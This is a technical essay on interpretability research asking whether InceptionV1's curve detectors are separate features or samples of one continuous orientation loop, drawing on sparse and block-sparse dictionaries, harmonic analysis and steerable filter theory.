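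Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine features, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, separated the three groups most cleanly. Cosine similarity failed to separate them. The test was small, but when the researchers ran the Ising method on a full dictionary without labels, it recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

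They still describe the method as a workaround, because features with mixed responses blur the pattern of activity. For curves, it would also leave open whether orientation is one continuous variable or a set of separate features. Separate features would show the same pattern, because neighbouring detectors overlap and opposite ones do not. Regrouping can show that the features form a family, but their tuning curves already show this.

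### What "arbitrary bins" could mean

If orientation is continuous, someone who calls the curve features arbitrary bins could be making either of two claims, or both.

The positions of the bins may be arbitrary. Eight features at 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on would then be no better than eight at 10, 55, 100 and so on, and the random starting weights would determine which set the dictionary learns. The number of bins may also be arbitrary, with the dictionary learning 8, 16 or 40 depending on its size and sparsity penalty. The calculation for the circle supports both claims, but only for a circle with no special angles.

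The number of curve features could be arbitrary even if their positions are not, or the reverse. A dictionary might always learn eight curve features because of how many dimensions the loop occupies, but place them at different angles each time, in which case only the positions would be arbitrary. Or it might place features at horizontal and vertical in every run because photographs contain so many edges at those angles, then fill the space between with however many features are left over. Mostly the number would then be arbitrary.

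We can test this by training many dictionaries on mixed3b, varying their size and random starting weights (seeds), and then using drawn arcs to measure each curve feature's preferred angle.

| Number of curve features as the dictionary grows | Preferred angles across seeds | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off | Stay the same | Separate features, or a loop with strong anchors |
| Levels off | Shift | A continuous loop that needs a fixed number of directions |
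| Keeps growing | Earlier angles stay, new ones fall between | A continuous loop with anchors, or real subtypes |
| Keeps growing | Shift | Bins that are arbitrary in both senses |

Even a perfectly stable result wouldn't prove that the network has separate curve features. Michaud and colleagues' experiments with varying intensity show that the number of features can level off even on a continuous shape. Stable angles could also arise because some angles are more common in the photographs. On a circle, the best spacing between directions is inversely proportional to the cube root of how common an angle is, so angles that occur eight times as often get directions at half the spacing. A dictionary could then return the same uneven set of angles in every run without the network having any separate features. To check for this, we could rotate every photograph by a random amount before collecting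 the activation vectors. Any angles that still appeared in every run would reflect something about the network.

The comparison between seeds also needs a baseline. Suppose two dictionaries each have 16 evenly spaced curve features, and the second set is rotated by a random angle. Each feature in the first set is then at most 11.25 degrees from one in the second, and about 5.6 degrees away on average. If the circle lies in a plane, even the worst match has a cosine similarity of 0.98. Most automatic comparisons would count all of these features as reproduced, although their positions were arbitrary.

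The same point weakens the evidence from matches between features in Gorton's dictionary and known curve neurons. If the dictionary contains many curve features, several would resemble a known neuron by chance.

### What retraining has shown so far

Gorton and Michaud and colleagues both trained dictionaries on mixed3b, but neither reports this test for curves. Gorton's first dictionary covered only the branch with 5 by 5 filters, and she later trained another on all the branches of the layer. The second dictionary also contained curve detectors, which were among the features most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch. Even the most concentrated feature in the dictionary had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch, and Gorton concluded that features spread across branches far more than she had expected. She did not compare the number or angles of the curve detectors in the two dictionaries.

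Researchers have run the test on language models, where individual features often do not reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B with the same data and different seeds, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Autoencoders with ReLU and the standard penalty, the type Gorton used, gave more stable features than those that keep the k largest activations. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break up activation space rather than a full list of the features the model uses.

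Low overlap between dictionaries trained with different seeds doesn't by itself indicate continuous features, because rare or poorly trained features could also differ between runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

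They also built artificial data in which some features occupied several dimensions. Different runs recovered the same subspace for such a feature but divided it into different directions. The continuous reading predicts the same result for curves. Their results on real models support this reading less, because curve detectors respond strongly and feed many later units, which makes them more like the stable features than the unstable ones.

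Bhalla and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama 3.1 8B when they compared different kinds of autoencoder. The directions in the dictionaries matched only weakly, but for activations on a known shape, such as the days of the week, the relative arrangement of the points was very similar across dictionaries. They conclude that features jointly describe a stable geometry even though the individual features aren't stable. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve their arrangement, so the instability of the directions is the more informative result.

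### When a split is real

However, a larger dictionary can also split a feature along a distinction that the network really makes. For example, Gorton's general and fur-specific boundary detectors share an orientation, so no way of dividing a circle into bins could separate them.

The way a dictionary splits a variable can reflect real structure, even when the variable looks continuous, as the years do in Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues found that most dictionaries had not only features for runs of neighbouring years but also features for the last digit, which became active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The years lie along a helix, and the digit features pick out its repeating part.

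Curve features could split in the same way, by radius, by texture or by whether an edge separates two objects. To test whether two features differ only in angle, we could take the images that activate one, rotate them by the difference in preferred angle and see whether they activate the other just as strongly. If they do, the two features are good candidates for pieces of one loop. If the second feature doesn't respond to the rotated images, something other than orientation separates the two.

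Real subtypes can also be tied to particular angles. One likely case is the mixed4a unit that detects the tops of cups and pans. Cups rarely appear upside down, so it is useful for a network to treat that orientation differently. Such a feature would fail the rotation test, as it should, because turning the image 90 degrees changes the evidence for a cup.

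## The experiment that finds the curve family in one subspace

Each unit in an ordinary sparse dictionary is a single direction, so the dictionary has to split a circle across several units. A dictionary whose units span several dimensions could represent the whole circle with one unit. Fel and colleagues, including Nick Cammarata, who led the original study of the curve neurons, built such a dictionary and applied it to InceptionV1. Their result is the most direct evidence so far that curve orientation is one continuous feature.

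They found a single 16-dimensional subspace that responds to curves at every orientation. They conclude that the large number of curve features in sparse autoencoders is "an artifact of the featurizer—not a property of the network". A featurizer is any tool for decomposing activations. The experiment shows that much of the network's response to curves fits into one small subspace, but a set of separate curve detectors could also fit into a subspace of that size.

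### Dictionaries made of blocks

The method starts from Bhalla and colleagues' model, in which an activation vector is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes. Decomposing the vector requires finding which shapes are present and where on each shape the activation lies. Fel and colleagues argue that sparsity should limit only how many shapes are present at once. A curve that is present may still need several numbers to describe it.

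They therefore sort the dictionary's directions into blocks of b directions each. A block g contributes

m_g = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_b d_b

where d₁ to d_b are its directions and z₁ to z_b are its coordinates. The strength of the block is the length of its coordinate vector, √(z₁² + … + z_b²). The dictionary keeps the k strongest blocks and sets the rest to zero. All the coordinates of a kept block survive, however small they are.

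Suppose only one block can be active, and two blocks have the coordinates (3, 4) and (4.5, 0). Their strengths are 5 and 4.5, so the dictionary keeps both coordinates of the first block. An ordinary dictionary with the same four directions, limited to one active direction, would keep only the largest coordinate, 4.5.

The length of a vector doesn't depend on which perpendicular axes we use to describe it, so no direction within a block is special. The coordinates can also be negative, because no ReLU acts on them. This lets two perpendicular directions cover a full circle, whereas a ReLU would limit them to the quarter where both coordinates are positive.

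For curves, Fel and colleagues used a version called the Grassmannian featurizer. The directions within a block are perpendicular and have length 1, but directions in different blocks need not be perpendicular. The featurizer computes a block's coordinates by projecting x onto the block's directions and multiplying by a scale factor γ shared by all blocks. Training adjusts the directions to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². A small additional loss trains the runner-up blocks to reconstruct what the chosen blocks missed.

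A probabilistic argument motivates this design. Assume that each block is silent with probability 1 − π and that the coordinates of an active block are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius R. If x is the sum of the active blocks plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most probable explanation of x is the one that minimises

½‖x − Σ m_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

with λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π), where V is the volume of the ball. The penalty counts blocks, so the extra directions in an active block cost nothing more. Finding the exact minimum is too slow in practice, and keeping the k strongest blocks is an approximation.

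The argument relies on the assumption that features occupy subspaces, but not that they form loops, since every point in the ball is equally likely. A block can therefore hold either one continuous variable or several separate features that share a small subspace.

### Tests on artificial shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on data with known features. They placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them single directions and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four features. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, and measured how much of the feature's variation that block reproduced.

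Their three versions of the method reached an average R² between 0.93 and 0.97. Reconstructing each feature from the true subspaces gave a ceiling of about 0.99. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reached about 0.53, even though it could combine as many of its best directions as the feature had dimensions.

An outside test gave lower scores but the same ranking. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained the Grassmannian version on similar data and got an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for a sparse autoencoder with the same number of parameters. Grouping the autoencoder's directions after training raised its score to 0.60 or 0.65, depending on the method. When the researchers made some features tend to appear together, the Grassmannian version stayed at 0.77, while the two grouping methods fell to 0.41 and 0.59.

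They also found that block dictionaries can still split a feature. In ten training runs with different seeds, single blocks almost always recovered the lines, spheres, helices and tori, but recovered the other shapes, including circles, in only some runs. When a shape split, it was nearly always between two blocks that captured almost perpendicular parts of it. Splitting occurred even when the dictionary had exactly one block per feature. When the researchers allowed eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split.

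The opposite error occurs too. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw cases in which one three-dimensional block had absorbed up to three separate one-dimensional features.

A block dictionary might make either error on curves, by splitting a single orientation feature or merging several separate ones. Neither paper describes a test on a ring of separate detectors with overlapping responses, so we don't know whether such a ring would end up in one block.

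### One block for all orientations

For InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle requires, to see how many the curve family would use. They then drew curves at every orientation, as in *Curve Detectors*, and recorded the responses of the neurons, the blocks, and ordinary dictionary features like those Gorton found.

In a radial plot, each neuron and each ordinary dictionary feature covers a narrow wedge of orientations, while one of the blocks is active across the full circle. This would also happen if the block contained ten separate detectors, since at least one would respond at almost any angle. To learn how the block represents orientation, we have to look at its coordinates.

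The block's contribution m(θ) returns to its starting point after a full turn, so we can write it as a sum of harmonics:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m₀ is the average contribution, and a_ω and b_ω are fixed vectors. The two vectors for each harmonic span at most a plane, in which the point goes around ω times as the curve makes one full turn. A harmonic's share of the variance is ‖a_ω‖² + ‖b_ω‖² divided by the sum of this quantity over all harmonics.

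| Share of variance | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Null test, first harmonic only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null test, first harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 34.3% |

The first three harmonics account for 89% of the variance in the block's contribution. The higher harmonics help make the vectors for similar orientations more distinct, as Olah suspected. On a flat circle, the vectors for two curves 20 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.94. With the block's mix of harmonics and m₀ subtracted, the average similarity for such pairs is about 0.76.

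The top row of the table is especially informative because it describes the network rather than the dictionary. Fel and colleagues don't define the raw response exactly, but they appear to mean the input to the block. This would explain why noise makes up 56% of the input variance in their null test, which is what remains after a first harmonic of 43.6%.

The raw response must also include variation that the block leaves out. When active, the block projects its input onto a subspace and rescales the result. If the raw response were only the part of the activation vector inside that subspace, the top two rows would be identical.

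The block leaves out at least a quarter of the raw variance. The first harmonic makes up 43.6% of the raw variance and 58.9% of the variance the block keeps. Even if the block kept the whole first harmonic, it would keep 43.6/58.9 of the raw variance, so it keeps at most 74%. The fraction it keeps of the second and third harmonics is only about half the fraction it keeps of the first.

This qualifies the claim by Fel and colleagues that one block reconstructs the whole curve family. A single block captures the general form of the loop but underrepresents the components that separate nearby orientations. The missing part may lie in other blocks, as it did for the split shapes in Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, or the dictionary may lose it.

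The raw response is low-dimensional whichever dictionary we use. Its first four harmonics span at most eight dimensions and account for 93.7% of its variance. This is good evidence that the network's responses at different orientations are closely related, although smoothly tuned detectors spread around the circle would also have most of their variance in low harmonics.

Fewer dimensions might be enough if we chose them more efficiently. If the similarity between two orientations depended only on the angle between them, the harmonics would line up with the loop's principal components, and no other set of the same number of dimensions would capture more variance. For the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that harmonics captured at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. Fel and colleagues don't report this comparison for curves.

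Their account of the curve experiment also leaves out the layer, the number of blocks that could be active at once, and any results from other seeds. The number of active blocks matters because a drawing of one arc contains little else to represent, so if the dictionary keeps many blocks, a curve block could stay active at every angle without being very strong. Seeds matter because every shape in Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, even those that often split, fitted into one block in at least one of ten runs.

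### What the null test rules out

Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so some variance in the higher harmonics could mean very little. Fel and colleagues wanted to check that the second and third harmonics came from the network rather than from noise or the dictionary.

First, they passed only the first harmonic of the raw response through the block. Because the block is active at every orientation, it acts as a linear map, which can't turn one harmonic into another. As expected, the output contained only the first harmonic.

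They then replaced everything beyond the first harmonic with random noise of the same total variance, drawn independently at each of 1,800 orientations. This noise spreads evenly over hundreds of harmonics, so each higher harmonic held only about 0.04% of the output variance. The measured second and third harmonics were 470 and 314 times as large. They repeated the noise test 200 times, so chance is not a realistic explanation for the difference.

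The test rules out the dictionary and random noise as sources of the higher harmonics. Neither was a serious worry here, since a trained network responds the same way each time it sees the same drawing. We already had reason to expect higher harmonics, because neuron 379's tuning curve is not a single cosine wave.

This null is easy to beat because the noise isn't smooth. With 1,800 orientations, neighbouring stimuli are only 0.2 degrees apart. The noise changes completely from one stimulus to the next, whereas the network's activations usually change very little. A smooth loop has most of its variance in low harmonics, so almost any smooth loop that doesn't lie flat in a plane would far exceed the noise level.

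A loop produced by separate, overlapping detectors would therefore also pass the test. To distinguish the two readings, the experiment would have to compare the real neurons not with noise but with a model of such detectors that has the same tuning widths and preferred angles. If that model gave the same harmonic shares, we could not use them to decide which reading is right.

### The 180-degree neurons

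In a 2020 survey of InceptionV1's early layers, Olah and colleagues noted that some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. Fel and colleagues say that these neurons read from the second harmonic, which also repeats every 180 degrees.

The symmetry matches. If a neuron responds equally at θ and θ + 180 degrees, its response can't contain the first or third harmonic, because both change sign after half a turn. Its variation must come from even harmonics, such as the second and fourth. A later unit could also isolate the second harmonic with a weighted sum of the block's coordinates.

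But the experiment measured only responses, so it doesn't show that neurons read from this harmonic, which is a claim about connections. Neurons in an earlier layer than the block can't read from it. Neurons in the same layer don't either, because their activations are part of the vector that the block decomposes, so they help to produce the second harmonic. Neurons in a later layer could read from it, but we would need to see that their incoming weights pick out the second harmonic, or that removing it stops them from responding, and Fel and colleagues report neither test.

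The measurements don't establish the broader claim by Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that the harmonics are symmetries the model has learned. The third harmonic repeats every 120 degrees by definition, and it appears in the decomposition of most loops that aren't flat. Its presence therefore doesn't mean that the network treats curves 120 degrees apart as alike. Showing a learned symmetry would require finding a unit or a computation whose output stays the same when a curve is rotated by 120 degrees.

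The researchers also compare the block with early visual areas in the brain, which combine a few filters to represent an oriented pattern. They predict that deeper layers will contain blocks that represent a contour's curvature together with its position on an object, as neurons in visual area V4 do. The curve experiment doesn't test this prediction.

### Are the many curve features an artefact?

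Fel and colleagues have a reasonable case against counting an autoencoder's curve features as separate parts of the network. An ordinary dictionary would split even a continuous circle into pieces, and a single block reproduces much of what those pieces represent. The block is also more convenient, because its strength shows how much curve evidence there is and its coordinates give the orientation. With separate features, a researcher has to work out afterwards which ones belong together.

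This argument doesn't apply to the neurons. Fel and colleagues describe both neurons and dictionary features as fragments of one shape. But the ten curve neurons in mixed3b, which also divide up the circle, formed when the classifier was trained. Their division is part of the network, so it can't be an artefact of a sparse autoencoder.

The block is also too large for the experiment to show that the curve family is a single variable. Ten neurons span ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block could contain all ten of their axes. A stronger experiment would shrink the blocks to eight, four and two dimensions, and check how much of the raw response the best single block retains at each size.

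Block dictionaries are also biased, towards merging. Suppose a clear curve activates three neighbouring detectors. They use three of the k available places if they are in separate blocks, but only one if they share a block, which leaves two places for other features and improves the reconstruction. Training therefore favours grouping detectors that are often active together, whether or not they represent one variable. Merging may be as predictable here as splitting is with an ordinary dictionary.

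Jerpelea and Ananthram's results suggest that this bias has limits, since making features appear together did not lower their block dictionary's score. But their blocks had only three dimensions, which leaves much less room for merging than 16 dimensions do.

A comparison of description lengths could help to decide which kind of dictionary gives the simpler account. Fel and colleagues calculated how many bits it takes to transmit an activation vector to a chosen accuracy:

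total bits = which blocks are active + their coordinates + the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

Blocks reduce the first term most. Choosing 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has four directions, choosing the same number of directions individually, 32 out of 16,384, takes about 330 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error, but they have more coordinates to transmit.

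The researchers made this comparison with 288 dictionaries trained on DINOv3, a more recent vision model. They fixed the accuracy at an R² of 0.8, about the lowest level at which image classification and segmentation still worked normally. The Grassmannian version needed fewer bits than an ordinary sparse autoencoder at every dictionary size they tried, and did best with blocks of two to four dimensions. Another version did best with blocks of one to three dimensions, and a one-dimensional block is the same as an ordinary dictionary direction.

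These results support block dictionaries for DINOv3 in general, but Fel and colleagues report no description lengths for InceptionV1. The preferred block sizes also don't support the choice of 16 dimensions for curves. If a block did give a shorter description in InceptionV1, it would show only that the curve features are related closely enough for grouping to save space.

### From drawn arcs to photographs

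The curve experiment uses drawn arcs that differ in orientation. Rotating an arc produces a loop of activations in any network, so the experiment can't show whether activations from photographs also stay close to the loop or fill the space around it.

If orientation is continuous, activations from curves in photographs should lie on or near the cone; if not, they could fill more of the block. This excludes corners, circles and other patches with several orientations. Fel and colleagues plotted block activations from real images for DINOv3 and found dense, connected clouds. They show neither such a plot for the curve block nor the photographs that activate it most.

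Their experiment on lighting in DINOv3 is closer to the kind of test the curve block needs. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving sun and searched for blocks that tracked the lighting. One block responded to all twelve models, and its strength followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object. A similar test for curves would vary radius, texture and background along with orientation. It could also show whether the block represents radius separately, which we can't determine from the harmonics of a single loop.

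Photographs would help show whether the block also responds to things other than curves. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, looked for blocks that mix unrelated things in DINOv3. They had a language model judge pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block. When they trained a standard block dictionary with object labels, about 68% of the pairs shared a specific object, part or material. Their own method, which also uses the labels to set the starting directions, raised this to 93%. Their dictionaries had only 75 blocks, so some mixing was hard to avoid, but the results show that directions in the same block don't necessarily share a meaning.

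### What steering can add

Fel and colleagues report no intervention on the curve block, so we don't know whether later layers use its coordinates as an angle. They did intervene on SDXL, an image-generation model, by setting a block associated with pretzels to different values while the model generated an image. This produced pretzels with different twists, and blocks for hats and cups of coffee gave similar variation. These examples show that positions within a block can affect a model's output, but the paper shows no results from steering with an ordinary dictionary for comparison.

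*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) makes that comparison in a model that controls a robot arm. The researchers told the robot to pick up one of two objects, then looked for a small set of features they could change to make it reach for the other. They tested these features on new scenes and compared the effect with that of replacing the relevant activations directly.

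| Where they intervened | Three-dimensional blocks | Ordinary dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| The word for the object | 83.8% of the effect, with 2.15 blocks | 81.9%, with 3.50 features |
| The camera image | 84.6%, with 20.40 blocks | 97.3%, with 36.25 features |
| The token used to predict the action | 99.7%, with 1.00 block | 98.2%, with 1.00 feature |

The numbers of blocks and features are averages over the scenes. Steering needed no more blocks than ordinary features in any of the three cases, but each block has three coordinates. For the camera image, the 20 blocks contain about 61 coordinates, compared with 36 for the ordinary features. The ordinary features also had a larger effect. Blocks did better on some other measures. For example, one block usually predicted the robot's position and progress better than one ordinary feature, though a block has three numbers instead of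 one.

Successful steering with a curve block would therefore show that the network uses the information in that subspace, but wouldn't by itself favour one continuous feature over several separate ones. Steering to points between the detectors' preferred angles would be more informative.

The InceptionV1 experiment has drawn little public discussion, and none of these follow-up papers repeats it. In a forum thread about the paper by Fel and colleagues, one commenter objected that the method still fits a dictionary to activations instead of reading the features from the network's weights. The objection is especially relevant to InceptionV1 because researchers have already traced the weights that build its curve neurons.

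## When tuned detectors and a continuous loop are the same thing

A continuous loop and a ring of separate detectors both have harmonics, so to interpret the shares measured in InceptionV1, we need to know what shares separate detectors would give. Fel and colleagues compared the measured shares only with noise, so the short calculation below is not from their paper.

### The harmonics of a ring of detectors

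Suppose N detectors share one bell-shaped tuning curve f and differ only in the angle they prefer. Detector i responds to a curve at θ with f(θ − θᵢ), and each detector has its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. If f is symmetric, we can write it as a sum of cosine waves:

f(φ) = c₀ + c₁ cos φ + c₂ cos 2φ + c₃ cos 3φ + …

where φ is the angle between the curve and the detector's preferred orientation. As the curve makes a full turn, harmonic ω contributes c_ω cos ω(θ − θᵢ) to the response of detector i. The average square of this term is c_ω²/2, whatever θᵢ is. Squared lengths along perpendicular axes add, so harmonic ω of the whole loop has variance N c_ω²/2, and

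share of harmonic ω = c_ω² / (c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …)

The result doesn't depend on the number of detectors, their preferred angles, or the heights of the bumps. Height doesn't matter because making a bump taller multiplies all its harmonics by the same factor. The result assumes only that the bumps have the same shape and that the axes are perpendicular, which neuron axes are by definition.

For a Gaussian bump that is narrow compared with the full circle, c_ω² is approximately proportional to exp(−ω²s²), where s is the standard deviation in radians. At a width of 20 degrees, s is 0.35, and the first four values are 0.89, 0.61, 0.33 and 0.14. Dividing each by the total for all harmonics, 2.04, gives the second row of the table. The last row uses a different bump, a cosine minus a constant, which falls to zero at 45 degrees and is zero beyond that.

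| Tuning curve | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, width 15° | 32% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 11% |
| Gaussian, width 20° | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| Gaussian, width 30° | 64% | 28% | 7% | 1% | under 1% |
| Cosine with cutoff at 45° | 46% | 32% | 16% | 5% | 1% |

Separate detectors 20 degrees wide give shares close to the raw ones that Fel and colleagues measured (43.6, 25.9, 16.8 and 7.4%). We could choose the width to fit these shares, but 20 degrees is also plausible for the real neurons, because a detector that wide falls to 8% of its peak response when the curve is 45 degrees off, and neuron 379 stops responding at about that angle.

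The match isn't perfect, because the measured second harmonic is lower than the model's and the harmonics beyond the fourth account for 6.3% instead of the model's 3%. Some real neurons may be more narrowly tuned than others, and their responses sometimes jump when the stimulus barely changes. Both would add to the higher harmonics. But a set of ordinary tuned detectors is enough to explain the measured shares. The shares mostly reflect how wide the tuning is, so we can't use them to choose between the two readings.

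### Narrow tuning needs more than a flat circle

We can also start from the loop. If it is a flat circle, a weighted sum of its coordinates can only give a cosine wave. A cosine stays above half its peak over 120 degrees, while a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 degrees does so over only 47. A linear readout that narrow therefore needs higher harmonics.

*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021), a paper on populations of biological neurons, describes the same relation. When tuning curves are wide, the population's responses trace something close to a circle, with almost all the variance in two dimensions, while narrow curves spread the path over many dimensions. The paper also suggests that narrow tuning can be useful because halving the width doubles every slope, so a small rotation of the stimulus changes the responses more, provided that the population still covers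 every angle.

In Anthropic's 2024 note, Olah considers adding a third condition to his two for linear features, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity, apart from some noise. He is not confident that this belongs in the definition, but such a requirement would be another reason for a network to bend a loop through extra dimensions, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its character counts.

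A threshold can also produce narrow tuning. Suppose the ten neurons' inputs lay on a flat circle before ReLU, so that each input was cos φ minus 0.71. ReLU would set a neuron's output to zero whenever the curve was more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation, and the peak output would be only 0.29. This is the cosine with a cutoff in the table, and its harmonics are also close to the measured ones. The higher harmonics in the layer's output therefore don't show that the signal before ReLU contained more than a single angle. We would have to show the network more than one curve at a time to find out whether it did.

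### How few samples fix the loop

If the tuning curve has only K harmonics, and there are more than 2K evenly spaced detectors, the similarity between the vectors for two curves has a simple form:

x(θ) · x(θ′) = N (c₀² + ½ Σ c_ω² cos ω(θ − θ′))

The right side depends only on the difference between the two angles. The loop, though built entirely from separate detectors, therefore has the same shape at every orientation. Ten detectors spaced 36 degrees apart trace exactly the same shape whether the first is at 0 degrees or 10. In this case, "ten tuned detectors" and "one continuous loop" describe the same object.

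Detectors can together determine an angle that none of them prefers. For example, suppose three detectors prefer 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and each responds with 1 + cos φ, where φ is the angle between the curve and the detector's preferred orientation. A curve at 20 degrees produces responses of 1.94, 0.83 and 0.23. Multiplying each response by the cosine of its detector's preferred angle, adding the products and taking two thirds of the sum gives 0.94, which is cos 20°. Using sines instead gives sin 20°. Three detectors are enough because the responses depend on only three numbers, the constant and the two coordinates of the first harmonic.

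Each further harmonic adds two numbers to determine, so a loop with four harmonics needs nine samples. In InceptionV1, the first four harmonics hold almost 94% of the raw variance, and researchers have found ten curve neurons in mixed3b. This suggests that the detectors' positions on the loop may be an accident of training, but that the family needs at least nine detectors, because fewer would leave some of the four harmonics undetermined.

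The agreement between nine and ten is loose, since keeping three harmonics would require seven samples and keeping five would require eleven. The ten neurons are also unevenly spaced, and double curve detectors help fill the gaps. Most importantly, the number depends on the tuning width. If training had produced neurons 15 degrees wide, the loop would have more harmonics and the family would need more members. The argument takes the width as given and explains only why neurons this wide come in a group of about this size.

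### The same idea in filter design

Long before InceptionV1, Freeman and Adelson (1991) showed in *The design and use of steerable filters* how to make a filter for any orientation by combining a fixed set of basis filters. The simplest case is a filter that measures how quickly brightness changes in one direction. Given one such filter for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical, the filter for any angle θ is cos θ times the first plus sin θ times the second. Because filtering is linear, combining the two filters' outputs in the same way gives the new filter's output without applying it to the image.

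According to *Deformable kernels for early vision*, designers of vision systems felt they had to divide orientation coarsely to save computing time and storage, so their algorithms worked better at some angles than others. The paper shows that a small number of basis functions can approximate a continuum of orientations, which makes the coarse division unnecessary.

In *Steerable Wedge Filters for Local Orientation Analysis*, Simoncelli and Farid (1996) designed filters with a chosen number of harmonics and found that each added harmonic narrows the tuning but requires two more basis filters. Their filters average to zero, so they need no constant term, and five harmonics require ten filters. A curve neuron's output can't be negative after ReLU, so it can't average to zero, and its constant term requires one more sample.

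They also wrote the link between the two descriptions as a matrix equation. One side contains the rotated copies of the filter, which correspond to our detectors, and the other contains the harmonics, each with its own weight. The matrix between them is a discrete Fourier transform, which is invertible, so we can convert either set into the other without losing information. Neither set is mathematically more fundamental. In InceptionV1, however, ReLU acts on the neurons and not on the harmonics, so the neurons have a special role in the computation that doesn't follow from the geometry.

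Steering can also approximate a detector for an angle between two existing detectors, whether or not the layer has a separate feature for that angle. With ten Gaussian detectors 36 degrees apart and 20 degrees wide, a later unit can do this for the midway angle by taking a weighted sum of all ten outputs, with some negative weights. The best such sum reproduces about 95% of the variance of a real detector's tuning curve at that angle.

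This weakens the inference that the network stores the features Gorton found between the curve neurons in superposition. It could, but weighted sums of the known neurons would produce similar tuning anyway. The steering argument is weaker for the largest gaps between detectors, because the missing 5% was calculated for even spacing and grows as the detectors move apart.

### Why a network might use discrete units at all

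Olah and Batson note, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2023, that networks often cover a continuous range with families of similar neurons instead of representing it directly, and they ask why. They compare the choice to a distinction from neuroscience. In variable coding, a neuron's activity rises and falls with the quantity itself, while in value coding, each neuron responds to certain values of it. (The interpretability papers that contrast value-coding with presence-coding use the first term in nearly the opposite sense.)

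The toy model in which a small network seemed to break a circle of features into discrete units is relevant because the network applies ReLU only to its output, when it reconstructs the features. In a linear network, nothing would favor one set of angles over another on a uniform circle. ReLU lets the toy network discard small false readings, which is easiest when they fall below the threshold for a few well-separated directions.

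The length scale ℓ sets how finely the toy model must tell angles apart. Halving ℓ halves the width of the input bumps and roughly doubles the number of harmonics. By the sampling argument, if the discrete units are samples of the circle, their number should also roughly double. If the groups stayed the same size as ℓ changed, they would need a different explanation. Olah and Batson's caution about training failures at the smallest ℓ applies here, because that is where we should expect the most units.

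### Several curves at one position

Everything so far assumes one arc at each image position. Photographs also contain corners, crossings and small rings, which are hard to represent with a single angle.

If the layer adds the vectors for the curves in a patch, and those vectors lie on a flat circle, opposite curves cancel. The arcs of a full ring also cancel, so the network would represent the ring the same way as a blank wall. Two arcs at right angles would look like one arc halfway between them.

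A threshold after the flat circle wouldn't help. With the inputs described earlier, each arc alone would drive a well-placed neuron to 0.29. Together they would drive a neuron halfway between them to 0.71, since the sum of the two vectors has length 1.41. The layer would therefore respond most strongly to an orientation that neither arc has.

An orientation profile avoids this problem. If p(φ) is the amount of curve evidence at angle φ, each bit of evidence adds a point on the loop, scaled by its strength:

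x = ∫ p(φ) g(φ) dφ

Each harmonic of the loop then represents the matching harmonic of the profile, multiplied by the size of that harmonic in the tuning curve. The layer therefore contains a blurred copy of the profile, with the first four harmonics well preserved and the rest mostly lost.

For a full ring, the profile is the same at every angle, so the harmonics vanish and only the constant term remains. Every detector responds equally, but the ring is still easy to tell from an empty patch, where none responds.

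A straight edge, like a smile and a frown together, has a profile with two equal peaks 180 degrees apart. Odd harmonics change sign after half a turn, so those of the two peaks cancel, leaving only the even harmonics.

(Curve neurons largely ignore brightness, so we can treat an edge between dark and light as a line.)

With Gaussian detectors 20 degrees wide, the even harmonics account for about 38% of the variance, so a straight edge loses much of the signal that a curve would give, but not all of it. Horizontal and vertical lines get different vectors because turning a line by 90 degrees reverses the second harmonic. Fel and colleagues describe this harmonic as encoding "orientation modulo direction", which would be most useful for straight edges.

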